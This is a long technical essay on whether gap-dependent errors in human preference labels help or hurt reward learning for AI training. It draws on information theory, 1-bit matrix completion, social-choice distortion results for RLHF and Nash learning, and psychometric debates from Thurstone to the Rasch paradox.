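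Rauh and colleagues show how a change before measurement can help, using an instrument that reports one of two states without error and the other with 10% error. Swapping the states before measuring raises the user's expected payoff from 1.40 to 1.45, because the error-free reading now applies to the state that matters more. But they note that no such change can raise the instrument's capacity, the most information it could carry under any circumstances. For a preference label the capacity is one bit, which a perfect judge's label carries when both orders are equally likely. Noise in the judge's valuation can't increase that maximum. It can only make a label carry some information about size and less about order.

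### Dithering

Engineers deliberately add noise, called dither, before a measurement. A sensor that reports only whether a voltage is positive gives the same reading for 0.2 volts and 0.9 volts. If an engineer adds a random voltage before each reading, the share of positive readings will be higher for 0.9 volts than for 0.2, so the engineer can estimate the original voltage from the average reading.

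*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies a problem close to reward learning. For example, a large table might hold a number for how much each user likes each film. The learner sees only a thumbs up or thumbs down for some entries and has to estimate the actual numbers. The table has low rank, meaning a few hidden traits of users and films explain all of it. In the simplest case, each entry is a user's number multiplied by a film's number.

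Without noise, the learner can't recover the table even if it sees the sign of every entry, because replacing each user's number and each film's number with any other number of the same sign leaves all the thumbs unchanged. If noise is added to each entry before the thumb is recorded, the learner can recover the table, sometimes almost as accurately as if it had seen the noisy numbers themselves.

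This result also weakens the objection that real preference datasets contain only one label per pair. Davenport and colleagues' theorem covers the case where the learner sees each entry exactly once. Repeated labels aren't needed because entries share hidden traits, so an unexpected thumbs down for one film changes the estimates for others. A reward model with good features pools labels in the same way.

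Their theorem also gives a best amount of noise. Let the largest entry be 1 and let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation s. Their upper bound on the squared error is then proportional to

(1 + s) · e^(1/(2s²)).

This factor is about 3,700 at s = 0.25, 11 at s = 0.5 and 3.3 at s = 1. It is lowest near s = 1.3, at about 3.1, and then rises slowly to 5.2 at s = 4. Too little noise does far more harm than too much, at least in the worst case that the bound covers.

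Simulations showed the same pattern. Davenport and colleagues built random 500-by-500 tables, added noise, and kept the signs of 15% of the entries. Recovery was poor both when the noise was so weak that the signs were effectively error-free and when it was so strong that each sign was close to a coin toss. In another test, on smaller tables with moderate noise of about 0.18, the error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of signs. The method worked at this noise level, which suggests that the bound exaggerates how much noise is desirable.

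They also tested their method on 100,000 real film ratings, given on a five-point scale. They reduced each rating to "above average" or "below average", trained on 95,000 of them and predicted the rest. Their method was right 73% of the time, against 60% for a standard method that used the full ratings. The test checked only which side of the average each rating fell on, so it doesn't show that the method recovered how much people liked each film.

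An engineer who designs the added noise, called dither, can do better than one who relies on natural noise. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds noise drawn evenly from −γ to γ before keeping only the sign (γ here is not a discount factor). If the true value y lies inside that range, the sign is positive with probability (γ + y)/(2γ). This probability is linear in y, so it doesn't saturate within the range, and γ times the average sign gives y directly. For well-behaved data, the resulting estimates come within logarithmic factors of the best possible accuracy. The method also tolerates natural noise of unknown form, because it relies on the dither, whose distribution the engineer knows.

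*Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) criticizes Davenport and colleagues' approach because the noise it uses as dither "is not under our control". A judge's errors are natural noise too. A developer can't set the judge's β to suit each pair, but can often choose what to ask him.

### Choosing the questions

The case for the noisy judge has so far depended on the pairs being fixed. If the learner can vary them, a perfect judge's labels also reveal the sizes of reward differences, and much faster than a noisy judge's labels do.

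Suppose the value of an answer depends on its accuracy and clarity, and a unit of clarity is worth ρ units of accuracy, where ρ is between 0 and 1. To estimate ρ, the learner shows the judge two answers, one with an extra unit of clarity and the other with t extra units of accuracy. A perfect judge picks the clearer answer exactly when ρ is greater than t.

The learner first asks about t = 0.5. If ρ is 0.3, the judge picks the more accurate answer, and the learner knows that ρ is below 0.5. It then asks about t = 0.25, and the judge picks the clearer answer, so ρ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each question halves the range. After ten questions, the learner knows that ρ lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008, which is 1,024 times narrower than the original range. Ten more questions would narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

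A noisy judge can't match this. Let a unit of accuracy be worth 1, so that he picks the clearer answer with probability σ(β(ρ − t)). The Fisher information in one label about ρ is β²q(1 − q), which is at most β²/4, so the standard error after n labels is at least

2 / (β√n).

For a standard error of 0.001, a judge with β = 10 would need at least 40,000 labels, and one with β = 1 at least 4 million. After ten labels, the β = 1 judge's standard error is at least 0.63, which is useless for a number already known to lie between 0 and 1. The learner can reduce the error by asking about larger differences. Comparing ten units of clarity with 10t units of accuracy, instead of one unit with t, makes the gap ten times as wide, which has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. But outputs can differ only so much, and the error still falls only as 1/√n.

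The sharper judge is better at every step here. The limit β²/4 keeps rising with β, with no peak at 92% accuracy, because the learner can always adjust t to keep the question difficult. The noisier judge has an advantage on wide gaps only when the learner cannot choose narrower ones.

This holds for any task in which the learner can add a known handicap. Suppose the learner draws t at random from the distribution of the noisy judge's error Z and asks a perfect judge whether A beats B by more than t. If it then discards t, the labels have the same distribution as those of the noisy Bradley–Terry judge. Discarding t is a form of garbling, so by Blackwell's argument the perfect judge's labels together with the handicaps are at least as useful as the noisy judge's labels for every purpose. They are usually much more useful, because a learner that keeps t knows whether the gap between A and B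 is larger than t.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a perfect judge compares lotteries over trajectories and always prefers the higher expected return, the judge's choices determine the reward up to scale, potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps. A noisy judge with unknown β reveals just as much through comparisons of whole trajectories. Suppose a bad output is worth 0, a good one is worth 3, and the learner wants to find the value of a fair one. It asks the judge to choose between the fair output for certain and a gamble that gives the good output with probability p and the bad one otherwise. As p rises, the judge switches to the gamble at p = 1/3 if the fair output is worth 1, and at p = 2/3 if it is worth 2. Ten questions, each halving the range where the switching point could lie, would locate it to within a thousandth.

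These arguments show that a learner can get a lot from a perfect judge, but they apply much less to a near-perfect human. Bisection works so well because it asks about near-ties, where people make most of their mistakes. A judge with β = 10 seems excellent when the gap is 1, because he errs only once in about 22,000 comparisons. But in the bisection for ρ = 0.3, he errs 12% of the time on the first question and 38% on the second, where the gap is only 0.05. He has about a 1 in 280 chance of answering all ten questions correctly, and a single mistake sends the search permanently into the wrong half. A learner could allow for mistakes by repeating questions and weighing the answers statistically, but that brings back the 1/√n rate.

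### Uncertain questions are not uncertain judges

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a learner can find a trade-off even when it can't choose the questions. In their main theorem, the person is uncertain about the situation he faces but never makes a mistake by his own standards, so the theorem doesn't support using noisy judges, though the paper's title might sound as if it does.

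The main example is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before she knows whether the patient is having one. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows that probability for each patient can therefore find c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If she treats at 22% but not at 19%, then c lies between 0.19 and 0.22.

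The observer needs enough patients close to that point. Let p_c be roughly the density of cases around the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions. With a density of 1, a 5% risk of failure and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 3,700 decisions. They also prove that no method can guarantee this precision with fewer than about 290. The error falls as 1/n, which is much slower than bisection but much faster than the 1/√n of a noisy judge. The bisection example would follow the same pattern if the learner asked about random values of t, since the nearest values on either side of ρ would be about 1/n away.

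Clear-cut decisions reveal nothing about the trade-off, c. If every patient is certainly sick or certainly healthy, a cautious doctor and a bold one will make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any ε below a quarter, any method of estimating c will be wrong by at least ε at least half the time for some value of c, however many decisions it is given. In their other example, an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him after a perfectly accurate negative test, but if he has symptoms and no test result, the decision shows how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

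They also allow for some kinds of flawed decision-maker, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence she ignores, it needs about as many decisions as before. If it also has to learn this, the number in their theorem grows with 1/ε², as it does for a noisy judge, instead of 1/ε. Mistakes therefore appear to make the trade-off harder to learn, at least when the observer doesn't understand them. Their results are a good reason to give judges difficult questions, but not to hire judges who make more errors.

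The method depends on what the observer knows about each case. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows every patient's probability of a heart attack, which they acknowledge is rarely true. They also assume that people minimise expected loss, which behavioural economists dispute. The bisection example requires similar precision, since nobody can order an answer with exactly 0.375 units more accuracy. In an ordinary preference dataset, the pairs involve many different trade-offs, but the reward model has to learn the features that describe them from the same labels. If it misses a feature, differences in that feature act like an unobserved handicap. Even a perfect judge's labels will then look noisy, and the model can learn sizes from them only as it would from a noisy judge.

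## Averaging over judges who want different things

When judges want different things and the developer is aiming for the highest average utility, error-free labels can put two outputs in the wrong order, which never happens when every judge has the same values. Gap-dependent errors can correct the order, because people who hardly care about a difference split their votes more evenly than people who care a lot.

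Suppose 60% of judges prefer output A by 0.1 and 40% prefer output B by 0.9, on a scale where the widest possible gap is 1. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If each judge gives one label without error, A wins with 60% of the labels.

If every judge has β = 2, A's supporters pick A 55% of the time, and B's supporters pick A 14% of the time. A's share falls to about 39%, so B rightly wins. At β = 20, A's supporters pick A 88% of the time and B's supporters almost never do. A gets about 53% and wins again. The winner changes near β = 16.

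| β | Share of labels for A | Labels needed for a 95% chance that B leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.3% | about 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | about 500 |
| 1 | 43.1% | about 140 |
| 2 | 38.7% | about 50 |
| 3.5 | 36.8% | about 40 |
| 10 | 43.9% | about 180 |
| 20 | 52.8% | no number is enough |
| No errors | 60% | no number is enough |

The most useful judges for this pair have β near 3.5. Noisier judges still favour B, but the developer needs far more of their labels to see it. With judges less noisy than β = 16, extra labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

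Random flips don't help here either. If otherwise error-free judges hit the wrong key 10% of the time, A's share drops from 60% to 58%, and A keeps its majority at any flip rate below 50%.

### Why noisy votes reflect how much people care

Near a gap of zero, the curve σ is almost a straight line, so A's share of the labels is roughly

1/2 + (β/4) × (average gap in favour of A).

Where the expected vote follows a straight line, a judge who cares nine times as much shifts it nine times as far from an even split. Saturation weakens this effect. In the example, each of B's supporters cares nine times as much as each of A's, but shifts the vote about seven times as far at β = 2 and only 1.3 times as far at β = 20.

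In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that vote shares reliably identify the output with the higher average utility only if the curve is exactly straight. With any other curve, two populations can have the same vote shares but different average utilities. Bradley–Terry noise therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

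Dither drawn evenly from −1 to 1 would remove it. A would get exactly 35% of the labels, and the developer could calculate the average gap of −0.30 from that share. Random handicaps would produce the same labels from error-free judges only if each handicap were worth the same to every judge, but an extra unit of accuracy matters more to some people than to others.

### The worst-case loss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a training method can lose when users disagree. They assume that users have their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and make Bradley–Terry errors with the same β. They divide the highest average utility that any model could achieve by the average utility of the model that the method produces from unlimited labels. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion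 of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it might achieve only half of it.

If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. It approaches 1 as β falls towards zero and grows without limit as judges become error-free.

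By the formula, at β = 5 a judge with a tiny gap shifts the expected vote by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a judge with a gap of 1 shifts it by only 0.49. Weak preferences therefore get up to 2.53 times as much influence as they should. At β = 1 the two figures are 0.25 and 0.23, so the votes are close to a fair measure of utility.

The proof constructs a population in which this imbalance hides the best output completely. With β = 5, suppose 19.9% of users value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. The minority's strong preferences and the majority's weak ones cancel, so every comparison splits 50/50. The special output has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for the others, but no method can identify it from one label per user. With β = 1, the same construction can hide only a small advantage,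 0.098 compared with 0.090.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set. If each output in the 60/40 example has zero utility for the people who reject it, B averages 0.36 and A averages 0.06, so choosing A gives a ratio of 6. Adding 0.1 to everyone's utility for both outputs lowers the ratio to 2.9, although people still lose 0.30 on average. The formula is therefore better for showing that saturation does harm than for measuring how much.

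### Nash learning and RLHF

Pooled votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even if every judge is consistent. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows, no single score per output can then fit all the comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores and looks for a language model whose outputs win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any permitted rival. If the votes form a cycle, this model picks randomly among the outputs in it.

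Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the formula above, so no method can give a better guarantee from one comparison per user. Nash learning can still choose badly when judges are sharp. With only two outputs, it picks whichever gets more votes, so it would choose A in the 60/40 example at β = 20.

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning. The upper bound in this case is the square of the formula, which is 6.4 at β = 5. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

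The exponential case needs three outputs, a, b and c. For nearly everyone, c is worth 1, a is worth 1/β and b is worth nothing. A tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at nothing. Suppose β is 10, the minority is 2 users in 10,000, and c appears in the comparisons 22,000 times as often as a or b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from their rare wins against c. The minority's votes give b slightly more of these wins, so the reward model scores b above a. If the language model almost never writes c and the drift limit prevents it from learning to, RLHF will choose b over a, even though b has an average utility of 0.0002 and a has one of 0.1.

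Here the judges compared outputs that the language model hardly ever writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. If the compared outputs come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs, and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. If the distributions differ, it grows roughly as βB, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities in the two distributions. Developers who collect labels on their own model's outputs are close to the favourable case, so the exponential result is more a reason for caution about reusing comparisons from elsewhere than an argument against RLHF itself.

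### Which voting rules benefit from noise

Whether errors help also depends on how the votes are combined. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) studies elections in which voters and candidates have positions in a space and each voter wants a winner close to him. Distortion is again a worst-case ratio, here of the voters' total distance from the winner to the smallest total distance for any candidate. In the paper's main example, a voter has an 80% chance of ranking a candidate above another who is twice as far away. The error rate depends on the ratio of the distances, not their difference, so the model is similar but not identical to Bradley–Terry noise.

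The table gives their results for very large electorates and m candidates.

| Voting rule | How it picks the winner | Distortion without errors | Distortion with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Most head-to-head majorities | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | Highest average rank | 2m − 1 | Below a constant, whatever m is |
| Plurality | Most first choices | 2m − 1 | Still grows in proportion to m |
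| Random Dictator | One random voter's first choice | 3 | At least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Plurality Veto | First choices, then vetoes of last choices | 3 | Grows at least as fast as the cube root of m |

Copeland and Borda use every pairwise comparison, so errors average out and the vote shares reflect how strongly people feel. Random Dictator uses only one ballot. Suppose one candidate is at distance 1 from every voter and 100 others are at distance 10. Each distant candidate rarely comes first on a noisy ballot, but together they come first half the time, so the winner's expected distance is 5.5 instead of 1. In head-to-head votes, the near candidate beats each of the others with 99% of the vote.

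Reward-model training resembles the voting rules that benefit from noisier judges. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each output any score ranks the outputs exactly as the Borda rule does. Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair before training, and the resulting ranking then follows the Copeland rule. Goyal and Sarmasarkar add that too much randomness may destroy useful information, an effect that can't appear in their results because they assume unlimited voters.

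### What the worst cases leave out

The distortion formula gives its best value when judges are barely better than a coin toss, but this holds only with unlimited labels. In Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for a finite number of users, n, the main error term shrinks as 1/(β√n). Halving β therefore requires four times as many users to keep that error the same, and lowering β from 5 to 0.5 requires a hundred times as many. They consider β ≈ 4.6 plausible, since a judge with that β picks their least favourite output over their favourite 1% of the time. The distortion guarantee at that value is about 2.34.

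Typical losses seem to be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion in whichever of six overlapping groups the trained system served worst. For Nash learning, distortion was 1.28 with error-free labels and 1.27 at β = 4. In a second study, where a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.36 and 1.32. Noise helped only slightly in both studies, even though theory gives no guarantee for error-free labels.

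It helped more to know who the users were. Brodkey and colleagues also trained a system that can give different groups different outputs. With error-free labels, its worst-group distortion was 1.08 on the coffee data and 1.07 in the persona study. At β = 4, the figures were 1.09 and 1.06. With very noisy judges (β = 0.5 or 1) and randomly chosen pairs, the system did slightly worse on the coffee data than serving the four coffees at random. About 3,000 labels were too few to learn from such judges. These studies simulated the errors, so they don't show whether real people err more on the coffees they care less about.

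This result depends on everyone having the same β. If A's supporters in the 60/40 example have β = 2 and B's supporters have β = 0.2, A gets 51% of the labels and wins. A less noisy judge counts as if he cared more, so noise corrects the vote only if the people on each side are about equally noisy. With one label per judge, a developer can't check this, because inconsistency and disagreement look the same in the data.

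Asking each judge more than once would be a better solution. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, estimate each judge's own gap from repeated answers and then average the gaps. If a judge picks A in W of d answers, one of their estimates is

(1/β) · (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

The estimate stays finite even when all the answers agree, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed per judge therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/D, where D is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. With a simpler method that cuts off estimates outside the possible range, the number needed grows as 1/D². In the 60/40 example with β = 20, the average estimate still favours A with seven answers per judge and switches to B with eight.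 At β = 2, one answer per judge is enough for it to favour B.

The method requires a known β and independent answers, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Existing data also rarely contain enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Halpern and colleagues describe results that need only two comparisons per judge if utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the outputs.

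## The same problem in mental testing

In the 1920s, long before reward models, the psychologist Louis Thurstone built measurement scales from the inconsistency in people's answers. In the 1940s, test designers noticed that a test made of very consistent questions can measure ability worse than one made of less consistent questions. Their remedy was to vary how hard the questions are. Psychologists still argue about whether the magnitudes they infer from errors are real.

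### Thurstone's unit

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to place things such as handwriting samples on a scale of excellence, for which nobody has a ruler. The same sample strikes the same observer as slightly better on one occasion and slightly worse on another. Thurstone defined his scale so that these impressions form a bell curve, and he called the standard deviation of that curve the sample's discriminal dispersion. The observer prefers A to B whenever his impression of A is the higher one. Thurstone's law then gives the gap between their scale values:

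S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here σ_A and σ_B are the two dispersions, r is the correlation between the two impressions, and x is how often the observer prefers A, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If he prefers A half the time, x is 0. At 76% it is 0.71, and at 99% it is 2.33.

In Case V, the simplest version, the impressions are independent and all the dispersions equal 1, so the gap is 1.41x. When the gap is one unit, the observer picks the better sample 76% of the time, compared with 73% in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

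The observer's inconsistency is therefore the unit of the scale, as Thurstone stresses in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*. He argues that a single impression of excellence is not a number and can't be twice another impression. Impressions can be measured only through the probabilities with which they occur.

Thurstone also saw that frequencies near 100% are poor evidence of how large a difference is. He weights each observed frequency by what amounts to its Fisher information, assuming normally distributed errors. If an observer prefers one sample in 99% of comparisons and another in 55%, with the same number of comparisons for each, the 55% result gets nearly nine times the weight.

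His law is more general than the Bradley–Terry model in that each sample has its own dispersion, which is larger when the sample is ambiguous. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, impressions of sample B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. Observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times as wide as the gap between A and B. A reward model that assumes one β for every pair would treat the two gaps as equal. Outputs that are long or hard to assess could easily lead to this error.

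Thurstone proposed testing the bell-curve assumption by checking whether scale positions worked out from different samples agree. Three outputs are enough for a simple version of this check. If a judge picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time, he should pick A over C 92% of the time under Case V and 91% under the Bradley–Terry model. A judge who perceives every gap perfectly but hits the wrong key 24% of the time would pick A over C only 76% of the time. A hundred labels on each pair would usually be enough to tell errors that depend on the size of the gap from random flips.

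### Test items in the place of judges

A test item is a question that a person gets right or wrong. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, describes each item by a curve that gives the chance of a right answer at every level of ability. He uses the normal curve, and later models mostly use the logistic one:

P(right answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope a is the item's discrimination. An item with a high slope separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it, while on an item with a low slope, many weaker people answer correctly and many stronger ones don't.

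This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a in place of β. An item corresponds to a judge who compares an output with a fixed reference output.

| Mental testing | Preference labels |
|---|---|
| Person's ability, θ | True value of the output |
| Item's difficulty, b | True value of the reference output |
| Item's discrimination, a | Judge's β |
| Right answer | The judge prefers the output to the reference |
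| Error-free item | Judge who never errs |

Georg Rasch's model gives all test items the same slope, which corresponds to a group of equally sharp judges. Allan Birnbaum's two-parameter model gives each item its own slope, as if each judge had their own β.

The unit is also unknown in mental testing, so the slope of 1 in the Rasch model is only a convention. *The emperor's new measurement model* (2011) criticises a model by the psychometrician Stephen Humphry because it isn't identified, which means no data can test it.

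### The attenuation paradox

Early test theorists scored people by counting their right answers and assessed a test mainly by its reliability, the degree to which people would get similar scores on an equivalent test. Validity here means the correlation between people's scores and their actual ability. Errors usually lower both reliability and validity, so designers expected more reliable items to make a more valid test.

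Harold Gulliksen noticed in 1945 that this advice fails at the extreme, as Engelhard (1993) recounts in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* A designer who wants the highest reliability should choose items that each have a 50% pass rate and that agree with one another as closely as possible. If the items agree perfectly, a person who passes one passes them all, so half the people score zero and the other half get full marks. Ledyard Tucker analysed the problem in 1946, and Jane Loevinger named it the attenuation paradox in 1954, after the statistical term for the way measurement error weakens a correlation.

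To see how much such a test loses, suppose ability follows a bell curve and every item is error-free and of average difficulty. People with full marks average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and people with zero average 0.80 below it. The correlation between score and ability is √(2/π), or about 0.80, whether the test has one item or a thousand, because every further item repeats the answer to the first.

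Items with some error do better. The table gives results for 100 items of average difficulty, assuming, as Tucker did, that ability is normally distributed and all items have the same normal curve.

| Right answers from a person one standard deviation above average | Correlation between two items | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 77% | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
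| 98% | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Reliability keeps rising as answers become less noisy, but the test's correlation with ability peaks when a fairly able person still gets nearly a quarter of the items wrong. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, likewise found that a 100-item test measures ability best when the correlation between items is below 0.3.

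Judges behave in the same way. Suppose a hundred judges compare each output with the same reference. If none of them errs, they all agree, and their votes show only whether the output is better than the reference. If they err more often when the two are close in value, the number of votes for the output rises gradually with its value. Agreement among judges corresponds to reliability in a test, so a developer who selects judges for agreement could end up with labels that carry less information about how much better or worse an output is.

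The best amount of error depends on the number of items. With 10 items, it is the amount at which a person one standard deviation above average gets about 93% of them right. With 100 items the figure is 77%, and with 1,000 it is 67%. A longer test averages out more error, so it can use noisier items, which bring the relationship between ability and average score closer to a straight line.

Tucker found it hard to accept how low the best item reliabilities were. He concluded that "it is safer for the reliabilities to be too high," as Engelhard quotes him in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*. He was right about short tests. With 10 items, very noisy ones (the 63% row) give a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for error-free items. With 100 items, the very noisy ones give 0.93 and the error-free ones still give 0.80. An output in a preference dataset usually appears in only a few comparisons,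 so Tucker's caution seems the better guide for reward modelling. However, a model with good features can also learn from comparisons of similar outputs.

### Spreading the difficulty

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for this purpose. It measures how well a straight line fits, but the true relation between score and ability is a curve because scores bunch together near zero and near full marks. An examiner who knows the curve can convert scores into abilities and undo the bunching. Lord therefore used a measure that allows for curves, and the paradox survived over a smaller range. In the extreme case, where there are only two scores, the change makes no difference because a straight line already passes through the average ability at each score.

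A simulation in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* (Linacre, 1996) gives an idea of how much the conversion helps. It had 1,000 groups of 114 people take a 40-item test, with item difficulties spread over two logits (the units of θ in the Rasch model). Linacre raised the standard deviation of ability across the groups from 0 to almost 10 logits, which has the same effect as making the items sharper and bunching their difficulties together relative to the people. The reliability of the raw scores kept rising, but their correlation with ability began to fall once the standard deviation passed 2 logits. For abilities estimated with the Rasch model, that correlation did not begin to fall until 3 logits. Reward models already make this conversion because they fit a logistic curve to the labels, so they should tolerate sharper judges than a simple count of votes would, up to a point.

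Lord also thought people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. An example item he plots in his 1952 monograph has a correlation of 0.53 with ability, so a person one standard deviation above its difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time. If real items are like that, a test of 100 equally hard ones would still improve if they correlated slightly more with ability.

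Designers can also avoid the paradox without adding any error, by using items of different difficulty. Suppose a test has nine error-free items, which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of people pass. The score sorts people into ten groups, and its correlation with ability is 0.97. That is about as good as 100 items of equal difficulty with the best possible amount of error. Varying the handicaps in the questions a perfect judge answers has the same effect.

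Ordinary preference data already have this variety, because each output is compared with others of different quality. An accurate judge who compares many outputs with one another will rank them finely. The extreme case comes up again if a developer compares every output with one fixed baseline answer. The developer could fix this by using several baselines of different quality, which would probably help more than finding judges who make more mistakes.

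Yet varied difficulty gives only a finer ordering. The correlation in the example reaches 0.97 because ability follows a bell curve, in which ranks and values rise together fairly evenly. If value instead follows a lopsided (log-normal) distribution, with a median of 1, a tenth of cases above 3.6 and a few far higher, the same nine items give a correlation of only 0.67. The top group then contains both good and extraordinarily good cases, and error-free answers don't separate them unless the designer adds harder items. This limit matters for reward models if a few outputs are far better or far worse than the rest.

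Some purposes don't require the finer detail. Lord argued that the basic question about a test is how well it discriminates for a particular decision about a particular person, and that one correlation for a whole group mixes many such cases together. If an examiner only wants to pass or fail people, error-free items at exactly the pass mark are ideal, even though they give just two scores. Similarly, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom argue in their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that many decisions based on tests are binary or coarse and need precision more than fine gradations. A developer who wants to discard every output below some standard should likewise look for the most accurate judges available.

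### The Rasch paradox

A set of error-free items with different difficulties forms a Guttman scale, which Louis Guttman described in 1944. A person gets every item up to his ability right and every harder item wrong, so a score of 2 means he answered the two easiest items correctly. The scale puts people and items in order but gives no distances between them. The Rasch model differs in allowing for error, and it does give distances.

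The psychologist Joel Michell thinks this should worry his field. In most sciences, better control over an experiment gives more precise measurements. But Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that if testers removed every source of error from a test that fits the Rasch model, they would be left with a Guttman scale and would lose the distances. He compares the testers to astronomers who see a dim star through haze and think they can make out planets. If the haze clears and the planets vanish, the astronomers should conclude that the haze produced them.

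In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell argues that without error, a right answer would show only that the person's ability is at least as high as the item's difficulty. The distances between abilities come from the assumed distribution of errors, so psychologists get "what they want most (measures) from what they know least". If abilities can only be ranked, the model will still produce distances between them, but those distances will be fictitious.

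Nearly the same argument applies to preference labels. A reward model learns the distances between responses from conflicting labels, under the assumption that errors follow a logistic curve.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer that real test data contain error and that few if any psychological tests form a Guttman scale. They argue that a theory that doesn't allow for error is therefore useless in practice, and that allowing for it is no sign of bad science. They accept that the models assume a quantity, but point out that researchers test these models and often reject them. Each test covers that assumption together with the others, as tests do in every science. Michell replies that psychometricians never blame the assumed quantity when a model fails. He says they drop the items that don't fit, and that by dropping enough items they could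 make the data fit almost any model.

Others, including Klaas Sijtsma (2012), deny that there is a paradox. Humphry replied to Sijtsma that it can occur if measurement is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, blame the confusion on mixing up formal models, theories of how people answer, and actual data. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, still holds that the paradox is real.

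Separating models from data resolves the apparent contradiction. Error-free data don't fit the Rasch model, so no single model loses precision as the data improve. Still, in practice, answers to a fixed set of questions can contain too little error to reveal distances.

Michell's comparison with the star is weaker than it looks. Some sensors can measure a voltage only with added noise, called dither. If an engineer removes the dither, he loses the measurement, but the voltage is still real. Distances that disappear along with the error may likewise be real, though Michell is right that they need independent evidence. The engineer has such evidence because he knows the distribution of the noise and can check the voltage with another instrument. A developer who only fits a reward model to preference labels has neither advantage.

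### Why a good fit proves little

A developer might try to justify the assumed errors by showing that the model fits the labels. Heine and Heene (2024) test this kind of reasoning in *Measurement and Mind*. They simulated 1,000 people answering ten items without error, so the answers formed a perfect Guttman scale. They then mixed in random answers in 5% steps up to 100%, and fitted the Rasch model to 100 datasets at each step.

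The model appeared to fit better as more of the answers were random. A standard test rejected it when up to about 35% were random, but from about 65% the fit looked perfect. Over the same range, a common measure of reliability fell steadily. Heine and Heene conclude that a good fit is no evidence that the underlying trait has distances.

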